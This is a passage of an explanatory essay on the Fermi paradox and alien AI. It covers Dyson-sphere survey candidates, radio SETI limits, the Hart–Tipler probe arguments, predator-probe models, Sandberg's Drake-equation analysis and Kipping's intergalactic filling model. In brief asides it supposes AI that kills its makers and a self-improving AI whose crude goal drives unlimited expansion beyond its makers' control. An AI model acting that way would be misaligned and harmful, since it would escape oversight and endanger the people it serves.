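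In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in the remaining six candidates and in three weaker ones, H, I and J, that the project had added later. If the infrared light comes from a galaxy, its source should appear slightly to one side of the star. They found strong evidence of this for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. D and I showed no obvious signs, but Webb found a galaxy behind D, so the absence of signs is little reason to think that candidate I is a Dyson sphere.

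Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – III*, estimated the masses, sizes and surface gravities of all ten stars and found them typical of mature M dwarfs. Their spectra of some of the stars showed none of the usual signs of youth, which makes it less likely that these stars have the discs of gas and dust that surround new stars. They still had no clear explanation from these data alone, though they noted the galaxies that Webb had found.

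Suazo and colleagues expected only about two of their stars to lie in front of a suitable galaxy. They put the chance at about 1 in 90,000 per star and multiplied it by the 200,000 or so stars that WISE had detected clearly at both long wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars were among those 200,000 only because a galaxy had made them look brighter. Using all five million stars instead gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high, since other checks would have caught many of them, but seven false candidates no longer look surprising.

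Galaxies may account for all seven candidates, but this isn't settled. Known dust-shrouded galaxies are too rare by a factor of more than ten, but those counts cover brighter objects than most of the candidates, and fainter galaxies are more common. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that these fainter galaxies explain every case. Three candidates have been confirmed as galaxies and there is strong evidence for two more, so the rest are probably galaxies too.

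### Radio

Radio searches have also found nothing definite, but this result is much harder to interpret. A Dyson sphere radiates in every direction for as long as it operates. A radio search succeeds only if a transmitter is pointing towards us while the telescope is looking, and its signal is strong enough, at a frequency the telescope covers, and in a form the software can recognise. Because all these conditions must be met at once, a search that covered a tenth of the possibilities in each of six respects would cover only a millionth of the combinations.

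Tarter and colleagues (2010) and Wright and colleagues (2018), both cited in Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), argued that searches have explored only a small part of what they could. Wright and colleagues compared the part that major radio programmes had covered to a large hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all the Earth's oceans. That proportion shows how little we can conclude from finding nothing, but it isn't the probability that a search would have succeeded, because it depends on how widely one draws the boundaries of the search.

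Future telescopes will be able to detect signals from farther away. Corbet reports estimates that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory under construction, might have a range of up to about 650 light years for a planet that transmits as the Earth does, and thousands of light years for the powerful radar that astronomers use to study planets. Searches so far therefore don't rule out a copy of our own civilisation a few hundred light years away.

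It is also unclear whether an AI would transmit the kind of signal that most searches look for. Garrett (2026) notes in *SETI's blind spot* that they concentrate on signals that each occupy a very narrow range of frequencies. Between about 1930 and 1990, the Earth's radio output came mainly from a few powerful transmitters of such signals. Since then we have moved to large numbers of weak devices that spread their signals over a wide range. The searches are therefore already a poor match for our own technology, and a civilisation may be detectable in this way only briefly.

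A deliberate beacon would be easier to find, but Corbet doubts that anyone would spend the resources to run one for millions of years when probes could bring back more information. If he is right, we should expect no beacons whether or not the galaxy contains AI, so their absence is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

### How far each limit reaches

All of these surveys would miss some kinds of AI. Ivliev expects successful expansion to consist of small probes and modest local industry, with no galaxy-scale use of energy. A ten-kilogram probe gives off far too little heat for WISE to detect, even if it were only as far away as the nearest star. Only searches for artefacts inside the Solar System could find one.

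| Kind of AI activity | Would we have seen it? | Out to what distance? | How firm is the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns over 85% of a galaxy's starlight into heat at 100–600 K | Yes, in most cases | About 100,000 nearby galaxies | Fairly firm, though the count of galaxies is rough |
| Turns 50–85% of it into heat | Perhaps; 50 galaxies are bright enough, but dust can explain them | The same galaxies | Moderate |
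| Uses a tenth of a galaxy's starlight | Probably not, unless the galaxy has little dust | The same galaxies | Weak |
| Encloses nearly all of a single star, at 100–700 K | Probably, if the star is in a survey, but dust can look the same | 80 light years for 545 stars; up to 16,000 for the largest survey | Moderate; about 1 star in 100,000 at best |
| Collects at least a tenth of a star's light, at 100–700 K | Often for Sun-like stars, seldom for the dimmest | About 1,000 light years | Weak, since the filters may reject real cases |
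| Encloses a Sun-like star in a sphere at 39 K | No | None | No limit from these surveys |
| Runs a powerful radio beacon | Only with the right direction, frequency and time | Depends on its power | Weak |
| Leaks radio signals as the Earth does | Probably not | Perhaps 650 light years with future telescopes | Very weak |
| Sends small probes or runs modest industry | No | None beyond the Solar System | No limit from these surveys |

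## The case that our galaxy holds no other civilisation

The surveys fit an empty galaxy as well as they fit one with many quiet machines. If no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, N in the formula E = N × a × s × v is zero, so E is zero however readily civilisations build AI and whatever that AI does. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that the galaxy must be empty because any other civilisation would have reached us by now. Much later, Sandberg and colleagues argued that we know too little about how life begins to be surprised if the galaxy is empty.

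### Hart's argument by elimination

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if others existed, they would eventually have settled the galaxy as humans settled the Earth. He saw four ways they could exist and still be absent: interstellar travel might be impossible, or they might have chosen not to come, not had time to arrive, or come and left.

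Hart answered the claim that interstellar travel is impossible with a fuel calculation. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc². If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, it needs 2.14 times its mass in fuel, so it sets out at 3.14 times its empty mass. It must also carry the fuel to stop, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again. The ship leaves with about nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, which Hart thought modest. He suggested that the crew could hibernate, live very long lives or raise several generations on the way, and he also mentioned robots.

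He then estimated how long settlement would take. A frontier advancing at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers paused between voyages for as long as each voyage took. So anyone who set out more than two million years ago should have arrived by now. Lack of time can explain the absence of visitors only if the first starfaring species appeared within the last two million years, the most recent of 5,000 such periods in the galaxy's ten-billion-year history.

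A disaster that set life back everywhere at once, for example, could have synchronised the two. Forgan (2019) points out in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that no known process could do this across the whole galaxy. Outbursts from the black hole at its centre would synchronise life only over distances of about ten thousand light years.

Most explanations Hart considered relied on the choices of alien civilisations. Such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants might have felt differently one or two thousand years later, and the species around other stars would each have needed their own reason not to travel. Hart made the same objection to the idea that visitors came and left, because it still requires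 every other civilisation to have stayed away.

This reply works well against explanations that rely on taste or fashion, but less well against a reason every civilisation would share. Hart had no such reason to address in 1975.

He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in our galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages is probably a waste of money. Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* reports that Senator William Proxmire cited the paradox as a reason to end NASA's search programme in 1981. The astronomer Carl Sagan got it restarted, but the Senate ended it for good in 1993.

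### Tipler's self-copying probe

Hart's settlers needed ships, crews and a lasting wish to move on. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan version of a paper he had published in English a year earlier, replaced them with machines. His argument has six steps:

1. A species that can signal between the stars has rockets at least as good as ours, or soon will, and computers as good as the ones we know to be possible.
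2. With those it can build a self-replicating probe.
3. At least one such species, or some group within it, launches one.
4. The copies reach every part of the galaxy in less than 300 million years.
5. No such probe is in the Solar System.
6. Therefore no such species arose early enough to have sent one.

The probe would carry what Tipler called a von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann. He proved that a machine could in principle build any device, including itself, given materials and a program. The probe would get its materials from asteroids and comets. It could also assemble egg cells of its makers' species and have robots raise the children in a space colony.

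The main advantage is cost. Tipler estimated that a fast, nuclear-powered probe would cost about three trillion dollars in 1979 prices, nearly all of it for fuel. That was roughly the annual output of the United States. But a species can instead send a slow probe on a chemical rocket for less than a billion dollars, with instructions to build fast ones when it arrives. Three slow probes would cost about a tenth as much as the Apollo programme. Everything after that comes "with no further expense to the original species", as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026).

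To estimate the crossing time, suppose that the galaxy is D light years across, that a probe travels d light years between stops at a fraction v of the speed of light, and that it needs t years at each stop to make copies. It makes D/d hops, so

crossing time = (D / d) × (d / v + t)

With D = 100,000 light-years and d = 5 light-years, crossing the galaxy takes 20,000 hops. Tipler's slow probe leaves the Solar System at 0.03% of the speed of light, which he thought chemical rockets could reach by swinging past Jupiter and firing again close to the Sun. His faster case assumes 5% of the speed of light and 100 years for copying.

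| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Time at each stop | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1,000 years | 353 million years |
| 0.05 | 100 years | 4 million years |
| 0.05 | 10,000 years | 202 million years |
| 0.05 | 50,000 years | 1 billion years |

Tipler rounded the slow case to 300 million years. The last two rows are not his, but they show that the argument depends little on quick copying. A fast probe could spend fifty thousand years at each star, and its descendants would still cross the galaxy in a tenth of the galaxy's age. The number of probes is no obstacle either, because 39 doublings turn one probe into more than 500 billion, more than the number of stars in the galaxy.

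Tipler used the absence of probes to set an upper limit on how often intelligent life arises. If about 100 billion stars are old enough to have produced a probe-building species, and none did, the chance per star is at most about 1 in 100 billion. Allowing for stars without planets, he put the combined chance that life starts, becomes intelligent and tries to communicate at no more than 1 in 10 billion for each suitable planet. This estimate requires no biological evidence, but it depends entirely on steps 3 to 5.

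Step 3 has drawn the most criticism. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) dismisses the whole argument as a "sophism" about what an advanced species must do. Tipler sometimes invited this criticism, as when he assumed in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that intelligent life inevitably expands off its planet and never stops. The original argument assumes much less. Almost any reason for sending radio messages is also a reason for sending a probe, and a probe doesn't have to guess which frequency the other side is using. Once launched, it carries on even if its makers die out. A single working probe, launched by any civilisation, would therefore be enough for the argument.

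### How intelligent the probe has to be

Tipler's probe must mine raw materials, make computer chips and launch copies of itself in a star system that nobody has visited. It can't rely on help from home, because a message sent from ten light years away gets no reply for twenty years. Tipler therefore specified a computer of about human intelligence. That may be more than the job needs. Bacteria copy themselves without intelligence, but only in surroundings they have evolved to live in, whereas a probe has to cope with whatever it finds.

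This requirement makes progress in AI relevant. Tipler said that humanity had the rockets to start exploring the galaxy the next day but lacked the computers, and he cited experts who expected a suitable machine within a century. That assumption looks much less bold now than it did in 1980. But it concerns only the probe's intelligence, and the probe must also manufacture every part of itself, including its computer, from raw rock. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes work towards 3D-printing whole robots from materials found in space, and argues that since humans are already developing the technology, others would have done so too. However, printing a robot's chips is much harder than printing its frame and motors.

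Tipler's argument gets stronger as our machines improve. If humans build a working self-replicating probe, nobody can say that we see no sign of aliens because such probes are impossible, and it becomes more likely that we are the galaxy's only civilisation. But if AI stalls well short of what a probe needs, the galaxy could contain thousands of civilisations that never managed to send one.

### Sagan and Newman's reply

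Sagan and the physicist William Newman disputed both the speed of expansion and the willingness to build the probes.

They had already proposed a slower kind of expansion in 1981, which Drake (1985) compares to the diffusion of a gas. A gas molecule changes direction at random, so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A line of probes that chose each direction at random would need about 20,000², or 400 million, hops to get 20,000 hops from home, which would take 80 billion years at 200 years a hop.

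Copying changes the sum, however. Among many lines of descent, some head outwards by chance, and those at the edge find empty stars to fill. The frontier then advances steadily, at a pace that depends on how fast the population grows. Diffusion is a serious delay for settlers who multiply slowly, and much less of one for machines with instructions to head for the nearest unvisited star. Sandberg and colleagues report estimates of the time to settle the galaxy that run from under a million years to ten billion, with most around ten million. (Settlement may also be patchy, or the journey harder than all of these models assume.)

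In 1983 Sagan and Newman argued that self-replicating probes would be dangerous to build. Copying introduces errors, and an error could remove any limits the makers had placed on copying. The probes might then consume everything they could reach, including their makers' planet. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Sagan and Newman thought we have seen no probes because every civilisation realises that building them would be suicidal.

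Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did, which makes the danger more immediate. If a one-tonne machine and its copies doubled in number every year, they would outweigh the Earth after 73 years, provided they could find the material. If they doubled every century, as in Tipler's faster case, this would take 7,300 years, leaving a good deal of time to notice the problem.

This explanation partly escapes Hart's objection because, unlike the one about the contemplative Vegans, it gives every civilisation the same reason for restraint. But it works only if everyone acts on that reason. Forgan doubts that a civilisation is ever united enough to ensure this, because once the technology is sufficiently advanced, a few individuals could launch a probe despite a ban.

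Tipler had also anticipated the fear of losing control of the probes. He suggested building the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them could not work, or programming the probes to set up colonies that would destroy any runaways. He also suggested that the makers might not mind losing control. He argued that a runaway machine with human intelligence would be a person made of metal, and that a civilisation that had outgrown racism might accept such machines as its heirs. That attitude would be surprising, but his argument requires only one civilisation to hold it.

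The danger also explains the silence only if it deters every civilisation. A civilisation that ignored the danger and lost control of its machines would leave a swarm consuming material across the galaxy, which should be easier to detect than a controlled swarm. According to Centauri Dreams, Dyson wrote in 1964 that a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" ought to be observable.

### Probes that hunt probes

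In a later variant, which Forgan credits to Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand in 2005, the probes are built but malfunction in a way that limits their numbers. If some probes mutate so that they no longer recognise the others as their own kind, they may start to consume them, because another probe is a convenient supply of refined metal and finished parts.

Forgan tested this with the equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes around a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out the probes that travel between stars, they change at these rates:

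- ordinary probes: bR(1 − R/K) − dRP
- predators: gRP − mP

Here b is the rate at which ordinary probes copy themselves, K is the largest number of them the star's resources can support, d measures how fast predators eat ordinary probes, g measures how fast predators multiply by eating them, and m is the predators' death rate. Predator numbers hold steady when R = m/g. In one of Forgan's runs, b = 0.6, K = 20, d = 1.333, and g and m are both 1. The populations settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators per star.

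Without predators there would have been 20,000 ordinary probes, so predators greatly reduce their number. More than a thousand machines still remain around every star, because predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Forgan linked 500 stars in a network, let both kinds of probe travel between them, and varied the copying rates, the resources and the traffic. The populations sometimes rose and fell over millions of years, but large numbers of ordinary probes survived. He concluded that predators are "in effect not a solution at all". All the rates are guesses, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but none of the runs suggests that predators would empty the galaxy.

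*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a simpler reason. The ordinary probes spread out from home in all directions at full speed. A predator appears behind them and also has to stop to copy itself. Predators that copied less often might catch up in one direction, but not in all directions at once.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a flaw in Forgan's model, and correcting it strengthens the case against predators. Forgan's predators can eat only other probes, but a real mutant would probably keep its ability to mine asteroids. When Chen and colleagues added this ability to the equations, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have, so the galaxy still filled with machines.

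They did find an exception. If the mutants can eat only the original probes, the numbers rise and fall or settle at a limit instead of growing without end. Chen and colleagues think this is more likely if the designers tie a probe's ability to gather material to its ability to recognise its own kind, for example with a "kill" code that stops a badly mutated probe from foraging. This resembles Tipler's idea of building the controls into the rest of the program. A cautious designer might therefore produce the kind of predator that limits the swarm, although Forgan's results suggest that plenty of probes would remain.

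Tipler's argument holds up fairly well against these replies, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. It is strong evidence that nobody in our galaxy launched a successful self-replicating probe long ago, if such a probe would still be noticeable. To conclude that the galaxy holds no other civilisation, we also have to assume that other civilisations would have launched such probes.

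### Why best guesses mislead

Sandberg and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on any assumption about probes. They argue that the paradox arises largely because people wrongly use a single best guess for each term of the Drake equation and multiply the guesses together.

A small example shows the error. Suppose a galaxy has a million suitable planets, and a civilisation appears on a planet only if it passes two difficult steps. For each step, we think the chance of passing is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, which averages to about 0.05. Multiplying the two averages by the number of planets gives 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or about 2,500 civilisations. If that were the right number to expect, the chance of an empty galaxy would be e^-2,500, far less than one in a googol.

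But there are four equally likely possibilities:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Expected civilisations | Chance that the galaxy is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

The last column gives an average chance of 43% that the galaxy is empty. The expected number of civilisations is still about 2,500, but nearly all of it comes from the one case in four where both steps are easy. The expected number alone therefore makes an empty galaxy seem much less likely than it is.

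Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars and a 3.7 × 10^-44 chance that there are none. When they instead drew each factor at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the Drake equation to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy in two ways. The first takes the values that other researchers have published for each factor and recombines them at random. The expected number of civilisations is below one in 30% of the combinations, even though most of the published totals are above 100. The second uses ranges chosen to reflect what scientists know about each factor. Its mean is 27 million civilisations, but its median is 0.32. It gives a 52% chance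 that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

These figures take no account of the silence. Adding it raises them, by an amount that depends on what one thinks the silence includes:

| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
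| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's energy among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The figures in the row about galaxies are based on a 50% chance that such civilisations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one.

The figure of 99.6% again relies on Hart and Tipler's assumption that other civilisations would have spread and that we would know. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of some general reason why civilisations never spread or never show themselves. Silence is then certain if we are alone and has a 50% chance if we are not. Starting from 52%, the chance that we are alone rises only to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5), or 68%. Sandberg and colleagues allow for this possibility and say that their conclusions hold unless one is very confident that such a general reason exists.

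### Where the 52% comes from

The result depends almost entirely on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts. Sandberg and colleagues calculate this fraction as 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is the volume and t is the time available. The time is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because life might need only a warm sea or a thin film of concentrated rare chemicals. The rate is far more uncertain. For λVt, they chose a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one start per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

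Half of this bell curve lies above one start per planet, which means that life begins on most habitable planets. The galaxy is then usually inhabited, because the other six factors multiply to about 3,000 civilisations if we take the middle of each range. The other half of the curve lies below one start per planet, typically by more than 30 orders of magnitude, and then the galaxy is empty whatever the other factors are. This lower half accounts for nearly all of the 52%.

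Critics can therefore dispute the result by disputing the curve. If we keep the other six ranges but suppose that life starts on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls to about 20%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls to zero by Sandberg and colleagues' definition, because even the lowest values in the ranges now give too many civilisations to meet it.

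Such a wide curve is open to doubt. It draws on a model in which a protein finds its shape by trying arrangements at random, which would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Sandberg and colleagues reply that nothing had yet evolved when life began, which is true, but the earliest life may have used much simpler molecules, and chemistry may have guided them in ways that we haven't discovered. The method is also lopsided, because a fraction can't be larger than one but can be as small as you like. Every additional doubt about how life begins therefore makes an empty galaxy more likely. Even discovering a possible new route to life could have that effect, if it widened the curve without moving its centre.

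The narrower range is also questionable, because it assumes that life starts on at least one habitable planet in a hundred. The usual evidence for this is that life appeared early in Earth's history. Sandberg and colleagues give this little weight, because any observers will find that life began on their planet early enough for them to evolve, however rarely it starts elsewhere. But we could have existed on a planet where life began later than it did here, so the early start should count as some evidence, though it is hard to judge how much from a single planet.

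We would need to know a surprising amount to restore the paradox. Finding microbes of separate origin on Mars would rule out much of the curve if the difficult step is starting any life. But Sandberg and colleagues intend the factor to cover life that can evolve complex forms, and they suspect that developing a genetic system like ours may have been another very unlikely step. Martian microbes without such a system would leave that question open. If we knew that life that can evolve complex forms starts nearly everywhere, and their other ranges were right, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would be about 10%.

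Counting extinct civilisations, whose AI might remain, makes little difference. If we replace the lifetime in their equation with ten billion years and hold the other rates constant, the middle estimate rises ten-thousandfold. But there is still about a 44% chance that the expected number of other civilisations, past or present, is below one, because a factor of ten thousand is small beside 50 orders of magnitude.

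Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is only weak evidence that the Great Filter is a disaster still ahead of us. We are much less certain about the origin of life than about the later factors, so the silence should mainly change our estimate of how often life begins. It lowers their median for that factor by between 7 and 10^37 times, depending on the evidence, but at most roughly halves their median for how long civilisations last. The conclusion would no longer follow if the early steps were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude, or if we were extremely uncertain about how many civilisations become detectable.

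### If nobody else is there, neither is their AI

The number of civilisations that build AI cannot exceed the number of civilisations. If we should expect only 0.01 other civilisations in the whole history of the galaxy, the chance that an alien AI has ever existed here is at most 1%, even if every civilisation builds AI.

An empty galaxy is also the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions about AI. It doesn't require machines to avoid expanding, die out early or stay hidden, and it works even if almost any AI would spread as fast as it could.

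The Earth scientist Craig Walton reaches a similar view by considering how AI would spread. He argues that AI which copies itself across the galaxy could not avoid natural selection. Copies would have to adapt to local materials, and messages between distant copies would take thousands of years, so the copies would become different from one another, and the kinds that spread best would become the most common. He therefore doubts that every AI would stay at home, and doubts even more that AI would kill its makers and then stay at home. Since we see no such machines, he thinks the most likely explanation is that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to come this close to building them. He calls this the "Rare AI" scenario and supports it with recent work in Earth science on how unusual our planet may be.

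Humanity is plausibly the galaxy's first civilisation only if civilisations are rare. If 10,000 arise over the galaxy's lifetime, the chance that a given one is first is 1 in 10,000, but if only two or three arise, the chance is a half or a third. Walton's conclusion therefore depends on the same uncertain biology as the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues. Evidence that the Earth is unusual supports Walton's conclusion only if the unusual features are necessary for intelligence.

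If he is right, we can't use the silence to predict what our own AI will do, because no earlier AI would have existed in the galaxy to destroy or spare its makers.

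## Machines spreading between galaxies

Even if our galaxy has never held another civilisation, machines from other galaxies could have reached it. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 25 million years to get here. That is a short time compared with the age of either galaxy. Any explanation of why we see no such machines therefore has to cover possible launches across a large part of the universe.

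### How few launches would fill the universe

The astronomer David Kipping worked out how few launches would be enough. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends Hart and Tipler's argument to the whole universe with a model that has only three parameters:

- how often an average galaxy produces a technology that spreads without stopping (λ)
- how fast the technology spreads (u)
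- the earliest date at which one could start.

A galaxy becomes "filled" when such a technology arises there or arrives from outside, and it then stays filled for ever. Kipping doesn't specify the technology, but self-replicating probes run by an AI would be an example. He assumes only that observers like us cannot arise in a filled galaxy. A filled galaxy need not look any different from a distance.

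The mathematics is simplest if we ignore the expansion of the universe. Let n be the number of galaxies in a unit of volume and T the time since the earliest possible start. Then

X = λT + (π n λ u³ / 3)T⁴

and the filled fraction is 1 − e^(−X). X is the average number of times that something would have filled a given galaxy, if we counted every arrival separately. The first term covers technologies that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from elsewhere. A technology that started s years ago has spread through a sphere of radius us, with a volume of (4/3)πu³s³. Adding up these volumes for every starting date gives the T⁴.

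Suppose there are 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), u is a tenth of the speed of light, and T is 9.3 billion years. A technology that started at the earliest date would now occupy a sphere 930 million light years in radius, containing about 970,000 galaxies. Later ones occupy smaller spheres, and the average over all starting dates is a quarter of that number, or about 243,000 galaxies. Half the universe is filled when X = 0.693, because e^(−0.693) is one half. This requires about one launch for every 350,000 galaxies (243,000 / 0.693).

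Kipping's full calculation includes cosmic expansion, which makes the universe easier to fill than this formula suggests. Galaxies were about 2.4 times closer together at the start of the period, so machines moving at the same speed would have passed more of them. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is filled if about one galaxy in a million has launched such a technology, or one star in 100 quadrillion. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough, because a technology that spreads ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume in the same time.

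The starting date matters less. The figure of 9.3 billion years assumes that launches became possible when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, because the Earth took about that long to produce us. This leaves no time for planets to form first, so some species would have had to evolve faster than we did. Kipping also tried a more cautious date, based on the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than the Earth. Rocky planets therefore probably existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old, and allowing 4.5 billion years for evolution puts the first launches at 7.3 billion years. At a tenth of the speed of light, one galaxy in 240,000 would then have to launch something to fill half the universe, about four times as many as with the earlier date.

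These figures assume that a suitable machine is possible. The average distance between galaxies in the example is about 15 million light years, so each hop would take 150 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. Commenters on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real device could survive its journeys and keep copying itself accurately. Kipping's calculation doesn't address this. If no machine can do it, λ is zero and the universe stays unfilled no matter how many civilisations it contains.

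Kipping describes the half-filled state as the tipping point of a rapid transition, because only ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe. But with the numbers in the example, the filled fraction takes almost seven billion years to rise from 10% to 90%, so we would not need remarkable luck to live during that period.

### Observers live where the machines have not arrived

If our galaxy were a random one, the fact that nothing has filled it would strictly limit how common launches could be. A galaxy has at least a 5% chance of being unfilled only if X is about 3 or less. For machines spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, Kipping's full calculation would then allow at most about one launch per 230,000 galaxies.

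But our galaxy is not a random sample, because we could not have arisen in a galaxy already filled with machines. Even if 99.9% of galaxies were filled, observers like us would always find themselves in an unfilled one. How much we can learn from being in an unfilled galaxy depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from all actual observers of our kind. Suppose we can't decide whether 10% or 99.9% of galaxies are filled. In both cases, every observer of our kind lives in an unfilled galaxy, so SSA gives us no reason to prefer either. If we instead treated our galaxy as randomly chosen from all galaxies, we would favour the emptier universe by 900 to 1.

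This result depends on who counts as an observer of our kind. If conscious AIs in filled galaxies count, most observers in a nearly full universe would probably be AIs. It would then be surprising that we are humans in an unfilled galaxy, and SSA would favour the emptier universe after all. Kipping avoids this by assuming that filled regions contain no observers of our kind.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells us to give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. A very low launch rate leaves plenty of empty galaxies but, if it is low because civilisations are rare, few observers to live in them. A very high rate leaves observers with hardly anywhere to arise. Kipping assumes that the rate at which observers arise is proportional to λ, so their number is proportional to

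λe^(−kλ)

Here k combines the other quantities in the formula, so that kλ = X. The expression is largest when kλ = 1, where the filled fraction is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

| Share of galaxies filled | X | Chance that a random galaxy is unfilled | SIA weight (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 90% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 63% | 1 | 37% | 1 |
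| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

SIA weights have to be combined with how likely we thought each launch rate was beforehand, so the 63% isn't a prediction. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) treats every order of magnitude of the rate as equally likely before applying SIA. Every filled fraction from 0% to 100% then becomes equally likely, so there is a 1% chance that less than 1% of the universe is filled.

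Without SIA, however, the same kind of starting point makes a partly filled universe unlikely. The launch rate has to rise only about 700-fold for the filled fraction to go from 1% to 99.9%. If our uncertainty about the rate were spread evenly over 50 orders of magnitude, the chance of it falling in that range would be only about 6%. Kipping and Geraint Lewis had used similar reasoning in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) to argue that civilisations probably occupy nearly all of the universe or hardly any of it. They accepted that we might live in a part of a nearly full universe that expansion has not reached, but thought this hard to reconcile with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales.

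The argument therefore depends heavily on SIA, which the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment gives a well-known reason to distrust. In it, a philosopher is so sure that the universe contains many observers that he keeps betting on it and goes deep into debt, even as strong experimental evidence mounts against him. Olson calls SIA the weakest link in his argument and says he would not be greatly surprised if SSA or some other rule suited cosmology better.

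Kipping's version also needs observers to arise in proportion to λ, which holds if a fixed share of civilisations launch something. But λ could be low even if civilisations are common, because almost none of them launch anything. Such a universe would be nearly unfilled, and SIA would favour it over any in the table.

Kipping similarly argues that SIA supports the existence of spreading machines. SIA alone would lead us to expect a crowded universe, but we have detected no other civilisations, so something must limit the number of observers. Machines that fill galaxies would do this. He compares this reasoning to Steven Weinberg's 1987 use of the conditions observers need to predict the size of the cosmological constant, which governs how the expansion of the universe accelerates. But Kipping accepts that machines are only one possible limit on the number of observers. Our searches have also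 covered too little for us to be confident that the universe isn't crowded.

### Why fast expansion gives little warning

We might expect to see machines filling other galaxies long before they reached ours. How long before depends on their speed. If they set out from a distance d at speed u, light from their starting point reaches us after d/c years and the machines arrive after d/u years. We therefore have d/u − d/c years in which to see them coming. For machines that start a billion light years away, this is nine billion years at a tenth of the speed of light but only ten million at 99% of it. (These figures again ignore cosmic expansion.)

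*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) built this effect into the cosmological model that Kipping later simplified. Olson compared expanding civilisations to the bubbles that form and grow when a substance changes phase, as in boiling water. He listed an accident with self-improving AI as one possible cause of expansion. In this scenario, someone switches on a system with a crude goal, such as maximising its performance, and nothing in that goal limits its expansion to its planet, solar system or galaxy.

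Olson also allowed for a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the stars around them. This delay shortens the warning further. If it were longer than ten million years, the example machines travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach us before we could see anything unusual.

The same effect determines how many filled regions we should expect to see. For launches that happened a time t ago, light has had time to reach us from anywhere within a sphere of radius ct, but machines travelling at speed u have had time to arrive only from within a smaller sphere of radius ut. The smaller sphere has (u/c)³ of the volume of the larger. At half the speed of light, machines from an eighth of the launches we could otherwise have seen would already have overrun us. At 99% of the speed of light, the figure is 97%. Since no machines have overrun us, we could see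 only launches that happened outside the smaller sphere and inside the larger one.

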